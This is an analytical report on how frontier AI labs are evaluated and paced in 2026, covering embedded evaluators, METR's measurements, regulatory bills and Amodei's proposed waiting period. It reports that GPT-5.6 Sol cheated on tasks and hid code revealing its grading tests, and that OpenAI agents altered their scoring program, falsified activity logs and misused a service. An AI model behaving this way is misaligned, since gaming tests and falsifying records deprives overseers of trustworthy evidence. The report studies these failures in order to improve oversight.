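On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic announced that it would work with the consultancy Accenture and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

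Several groups have proposed conditions for embedding evaluators in AI labs. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked labs to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, let them publish their findings and protect them from retaliation. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the lab, which may be harder for a large consultancy than for a nonprofit.

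GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Anthropic released a new version of Mythos every ten to twelve weeks in 2026, so a quarterly report could arrive after the next version was out. Evaluators would also need a way to raise urgent problems between reports, which the GovAI researchers recommend.

By mid-October, Anthropic had given a METR team access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

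METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from that run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work.

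Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms for Apollo Research show some of the difficulty. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

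These pilots have lasted only a few weeks, so there is little evidence yet that embedded evaluators shorten the assurance cycle. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if companies give them too few resources or ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Why METR could not put a ceiling on Mythos 5

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, is a good example of a measure that worked well until the models outgrew it. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then ran AI models on the same ones. In a simple version of the calculation, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

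*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Testers can estimate *h* well only if some tasks are long enough for the model to fail often. Suppose *b* is 1 and the longest tasks take eight hours. A model with a horizon of 50 hours would succeed on 86% of them, and one with a horizon of 100 hours on 93%. With ten such tasks, the chance of exactly nine successes is 36% for the first model and 37% for the second, so testers who saw nine successes could hardly tell which of the two models they had.

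METR had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities using its hardest software tasks. METR wrote that it would have to develop more hard, ready-to-use tasks to set one from testing alone.

METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, the model also chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information. These observations supported METR's cautious view that the model could not reliably run a research project for weeks. But they are much weaker evidence than a consistent failure, because a few mistakes do not show how often a model makes them.

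In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in the year, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra warned that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already completed some well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

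Cheating complicated METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model its usual tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day, and found a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it.

METR had to decide how to count attempts in which a model cheated. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the testers count cheating as failure and 70% if they count it as success. If they discard the four tasks, the rate is 50% (three out of six), but they lose 40% of their data.

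Each way of handling attempts in which a model cheats can mislead. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding them may leave an unusually easy set of tasks, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

For Sol, the choice moved the estimated time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270. The lower figure put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the resulting estimate of 71 hours very uncertain.

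Tasks with fewer loopholes would have made it easier for METR to decide how to count the attempts, and so would a rule, agreed beforehand, on what the score should measure. Longer access to Sol would not have settled the question. METR also noted that a model's rate of cheating can depend on how the instructions are worded, so two careful evaluators could get different results from the same model.

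### What METR changed in November

In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues tried to restore some room at the top of the scale by adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. For the longest tasks, METR relied on estimates of how long a person would need. This saves a great deal of expert time but makes the scale less certain, because people often misjudge how long an unfamiliar project will take.

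The models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. This is partly because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought researchers needed to do much more.

Models are nearing the maximum score on the tasks that a computer can grade quickly. The tasks that still separate a strong model from a skilled researcher often need a human grader, and sometimes several, who may disagree. Useful testing may therefore become slower as models improve, even while the computers running it become faster.

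Measuring people who work with AI has also become harder. In February, METR said that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates studies that time one task at a time. It was considering analysing the agents' records automatically instead.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its longer study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to models.

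METR measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's summary score for many benchmarks, the same scale on which Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were nearly level. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

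METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to less well-defined research.

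Readers can check only part of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which, according to Mowshowitz, included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR concluded that no obvious bottleneck would stop the acceleration, but the public can't see much of the argument for that conclusion. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The study also showed why access to internal documents matters. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the version METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a speedup above two plausible.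 METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

The public statement was defensible, but a reader would have found it more reassuring than the private one. No amount of API testing would have revealed the difference.

### Whether to produce evidence or verify it

After the September pledges, many people expected embedded evaluators to audit whether labs were keeping their safety commitments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this puts the steps in the wrong order, because an auditor first needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. Labs' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to prove or disprove, and no lab makes public claims covering all the important questions.

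She wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many different ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Competing labs could then copy methods that work, and researchers outside the industry could help decide how much caution is enough. Publication would also expose poor evaluators, since other scientists could see how they had reached their conclusions. She thinks the industry can agree on technical standards worth enforcing only after this happens.

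Apollo Research instead proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. It will assess four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against the company and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims are much more precise than "the risk is low", and this addresses part of Cotra's objection. But an evaluator who checks a fixed list may overlook a danger that is missing from it.

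The two approaches can support each other, since open-ended research may suggest which claims to test next. Secrecy is a harder problem for Cotra's plan. She acknowledges that some redaction is unavoidable, and that METR withheld its prompts and code when it published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Anthropic study was much further from her ideal. METR produced much evidence, but outsiders cannot use most of the best evidence to form their own view or build a standard.

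### What is in short supply

Extra time helps when evaluators have a suitable test but have not finished using it. They can repair a broken tool, rerun a test that gave a surprising result or recruit more experts. Evaluators can gain some of this time without delaying a release by starting early and working in parallel, both of which are easier when they are embedded.

More time alone would not have let METR set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, because METR had run out of hard enough tasks. Labs can reduce this shortage by paying for new tests before the next model exists, much as governments paid for vaccine doses before the trials ended. If a set of fifty long tasks costs $1 million to write and another $1 million to calibrate, 1% of the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest would pay for ten sets. Labs may find it harder to recruit specialists who can write the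 tasks than to fund the work.

The shortage of agreed standards is the most serious shortage, because faster or better tests do not remove it. METR had a result for GPT-5.6 Sol but no accepted way to count the cheating. At Anthropic, METR had eleven weeks and unusually good data, yet the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, a range that includes the factor of two that mattered to the company's policy. Labs could start with modest rules, such as writing down before each evaluation how testers will score a cheating attempt and which calculation will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

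## How far the evidence from other industries applies to AI labs

The best evidence on hurried checks comes from drug regulators, patent offices, banks and software firms. AI labs have released too few models to supply much of their own, and nobody has measured how many dangers their tests missed. Anyone who uses the older evidence to predict what will happen at the labs is arguing by analogy, roughly as follows:

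1. In other industries, checks got worse when reviewers had too little time.
2. The causes were commercial incentives and limited capacity, which AI labs share.
3. Remedies that worked in those industries will therefore work at AI labs.

### Testing the three premises

Time pressure weakens some checks. The patent study is the strongest evidence, because it followed the same examiners as they were given less time. But the drugs that the FDA reviewed fastest had fewer safety problems than average, and Firefox did not have significantly more bugs after its releases sped up. Time pressure is most likely to weaken a check when reviewers have to judge a disputed case. Much of an AI lab's safety work involves such judgements, for instance when three chemists disagree about how much a model helped them. Accidents are weaker evidence, because people rarely investigate a hurried check that did no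 harm.

AI labs share the incentives found in other industries. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic also sold shares to the public that November, so it now answers to stockholders. But investors do not always punish delay. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that markets make every delay impossible.

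The comparison with other industries is weaker on capacity. An overloaded lending centre can hire more staff to do the same work, whereas AI labs have plenty of money but lack hard enough tests and agreed ways to interpret the results. The premise that development outpaces safety checks also leaves out a cause that mattered at NASA, where engineers did not understand why the shuttle's seals were eroding. Labs often can't explain their models' behaviour either, and more reviewers would not necessarily change that.

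The conclusion about remedies is the weakest step, because each remedy works only under certain conditions. Google's error budget needs failures that are frequent and easy to count. A regulator's power to refuse needs a law behind it and someone willing to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers.

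### Five differences between AI models and other products

| | Medicines | Banks' risk models | Ordinary software | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outside body refuse release? | Yes | Yes, if the model sets capital | Rarely | In the US, sometimes, without clear rules |
| Can the maker take it back? | Yes, often slowly | Yes | Usually | Only while the lab controls every copy |
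| Does harm show up in ordinary use? | Often, unless it is rare | Sometimes only in a crisis | Usually | The worst kinds may not |
| Do agreed tests exist? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | For few of the main dangers |
| Can it recognise or affect its own test? | No | No | Only if someone programs it to | Yes |

The evidence from drug regulation is too hopeful a guide to AI labs, because FDA reviewers could refuse a drug. Even so, the FDA made worrying decisions near deadlines. Outside evaluators at AI labs cannot refuse a model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues found no lab that had described who outside the company could stop anything. The US government held back some models in 2026, but companies could not predict when it would. The Boeing 737 MAX may be a closer comparison. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

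Ease of recall is the only difference that makes the record from other industries look too pessimistic for AI labs, at least for models that run on the lab's own computers. Makena stayed on sale for about four years after its second trial failed. A lab can switch off a hosted model for every customer at once, as Anthropic showed when it suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief copies them, nobody can recall every copy, so even Makena's slow withdrawal is too optimistic a comparison for those models.

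Researchers could count recalls and safety warnings for drugs and devices because the harm arose in ordinary use. That record is too hopeful a guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain, so a year without reports is weak evidence that this danger is low. Misbehaving agents are easier to notice because they leave traces on the lab's own systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI rebuilt a service its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Staff who examine such traces promptly could learn about the danger from agents without waiting for a disaster.

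The record from other industries is also too hopeful a guide to AI labs, because labs lack agreed tests and seldom have a fixed pass mark like the one in a drug trial. Labs can, however, copy a model, run the same test on it thousands of times and reset it after each attempt, which drug companies can't do with a patient. This gives labs more data, but they still have to agree on how to interpret it.

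Volkswagen is the nearest precedent for a product that recognises its own test. Between 2009 and 2015, the company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. It may even interfere with the result. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Checks in other industries hardly ever had to allow for such behaviour, so their record gives much too optimistic a picture of how well checks will work at AI labs. Labs can partly copy the remedy from the Volkswagen case by testing models on realistic work, but a model's records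 are useful evidence only if the model cannot edit them.

### The case for moving quickly anyway

Someone can accept all this and still think that labs shouldn't slow down, because delay also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year could mean that a great many people die of diseases that AI would have cured in time.

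The argument that delay harms society is much weaker when only one lab delays. If Anthropic releases a model six weeks late, most of its customers can use an older Claude or a rival's model in the meantime, so Anthropic bears most of the loss. If the whole industry slows down, no company falls behind the others, but patients and customers everywhere wait longer. Estimates of what society loses from delay are therefore relevant mainly to proposals that bind every lab.

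Frequent small releases can also be safer than rare large ones. Engineers find a fault more easily when little has changed, and DORA's surveys suggest that saving up changes makes releases riskier. If a lab holds back releases but keeps training, its next public release will be a larger jump in capability. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse. If its internal models keep improving in the meantime, outside defenders will have more to adapt to when the pause ends.

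Small steps are safer only if someone checks each one before the next. Steps taken close together are not necessarily small, because a few weeks of extra training can change a model in ways nobody intended.

The remaining argument for speed is that labs learn from building and using their models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to scheme or carry out attacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to have built them, but it is also a reason to wait before building the next model, because researchers would still have plenty to learn in the meantime. Learning from use favours speed only when researchers need the next model to answer a question that they can't answer with existing ones.

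### Publishing how long models take to build and check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish two durations for each new generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a predefined review. The review should establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They use time to check rather than time to understand because a defined review has an end and understanding may never be complete.

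The lab would also publish a completion rule, fixed in advance, stating what must be finished before its next big step. For instance, the rule might bar the next training run until evaluators had completed certain tests and staff had reviewed every serious incident. Any lab could start publishing the rule and both durations on its own, without revealing technical secrets or slowing down.

Both durations are easy to manipulate. A lab can shorten the time to check by narrowing the review, or by declaring it finished when the team still does not understand the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect labs to start timing the build late and stop early. That would make the lab look worse, since checks seem slower next to a shorter build. To improve the comparison, a lab would start timing early and include months of preparation. But a late start would help the lab in another way, by hiding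 that it had begun training the next model before it finished reviewing the last.

To prevent this, the proposal would have an independent supervisor keep both clocks, store the raw logs and publish any change to the counting rules. The building clock would record each stage separately. An independent body would define what counts as a complete review. Until the supervisor exists, the lab would keep its own clocks and publish its definitions.

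Even accurate figures for build and review times can hide an assurance gap if work on several models overlaps. Suppose a lab takes 20 weeks to build each model, outsiders take 12 weeks to check it, and the lab starts a new model every eight weeks. Checking is faster than building, but the first model is ready in week 20 and its review ends in week 32. By then the second model has been ready for four weeks and two more are in training. Labs should therefore also publish the interval between models, which determines whether the checks can keep up.

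At first, each lab would set its own trigger and could override it with little consequence beyond embarrassment. Under the plan, a contract, and later a law, would give an outside supervisor the power to stop a lab that has not met the rule. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks similarly let their shared clearing house examine them when rumours spread, publish its findings and expel those that failed. Publication alone would mainly make shortened reviews and review debt easier to see, but with an outside supervisor it could also replace improvised pauses with holds that everyone can anticipate.

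### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and how much a company must prove.

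| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Rule for release | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
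| Limits on pace | None directly | None directly | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities or inputs |

Requiring approval and giving the regulator a power to block differ mainly in what happens when the regulator runs out of time. If a lab needs approval, as under MONITOR, an unfinished review delays the release. This protects the public from rushed decisions, but it could create a backlog like the one in Europe, where some banks waited years for permission to change a model. If the regulator has to act to stop a release, the lab may release the model before the review is finished, much as a hurried patent examiner grants the patent.

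A rule about release also does little for staff who are already using the model. The SAFE AI draft goes further and would have the government test a model before a lab deploys it, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit the growth of a lab's capabilities or the inputs to developing its models. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress depended heavily on the method, so a lab and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the lab had broken a limit on capabilities.

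The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI draft became law, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release six or seven more versions of Mythos in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics more generally as slow. However, a new regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards, and would have an immediate backlog if it opened without them.

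Under all three proposals, a government department would apply the rules, so the president's views would matter a great deal. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its message to the labs as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so it does not oppose every check. But an administration that prefers self-regulation might leave a power to block unused, as the Swiss supervisor did with Credit Suisse.

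It may also never receive that power. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor, expects the president to veto any AI regulation that passes (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill would then need enough Republican votes to override the veto. So far, the SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

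### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wrote in September that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he did not ask anyone to stop training. Slowing down would give labs time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had. He thought that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

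Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific and proposes five principles for a law. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit how quickly labs could use new models to improve later ones. Finally, Parekh explains, it would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass, in training or deployment, without matching gains in safety and security.

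The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period. After producing a significantly more capable model, a lab could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

A fixed wait slows a lab proportionally more as AI speeds up its research. If each generation takes ten weeks of work, all of which needs the previous model, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 12 weeks and a 90-day wait stretches it to about 23. If AI cuts the work to one week, the cycles become three weeks and about 14 weeks. However fast the research gets, a lab where each model helps build the next can complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

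Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, to pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Safety researchers can use the new model during the wait. METR usually had ten business days, also two weeks, with a new Claude model in 2026, so outsiders could complete a short evaluation if Anthropic gave them access on the first day. But the pledge covers only the days after training, so it is unclear whether staff may use a strong checkpoint before training ends.

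In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the pledge hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations separate current models from one that escapes human control, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. The same calculation using Amodei's legal minimum gives 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to the year or two he hoped for in September. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic answers with the competitive argument, which is weakest for dangers that come from its own models.

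Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei writes that the delay did not follow an incident, so it is more of a precaution than the summer's pauses. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether it is enough depends on what the company finds. Anthropic chose when to start the delay and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress, but nobody outside the company can make it wait longer.

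Amodei agrees that the public should not rely on companies to regulate themselves, since one careless lab could put everyone at risk. Some critics doubt that he should have much say in the rules. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current positions would benefit the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low to serve as a model.

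Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for doubt. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay called for the government to have the power to block releases and internal training. The bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than the draft bill or the essay.

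A law along Amodei's lines would move the trigger from the lab to the government and cover internal deployment as well as release. But a waiting period ends on schedule even if evaluators have just found something they can't explain. Lawmakers could fix this by adding the completion rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, so that a lab had to wait at least 60 days and also finish its review. The minimum wait would remove the reward for rushing the review. An agency would have to decide when the review was complete, because a lab eager to use its new model would be tempted to decide too early.
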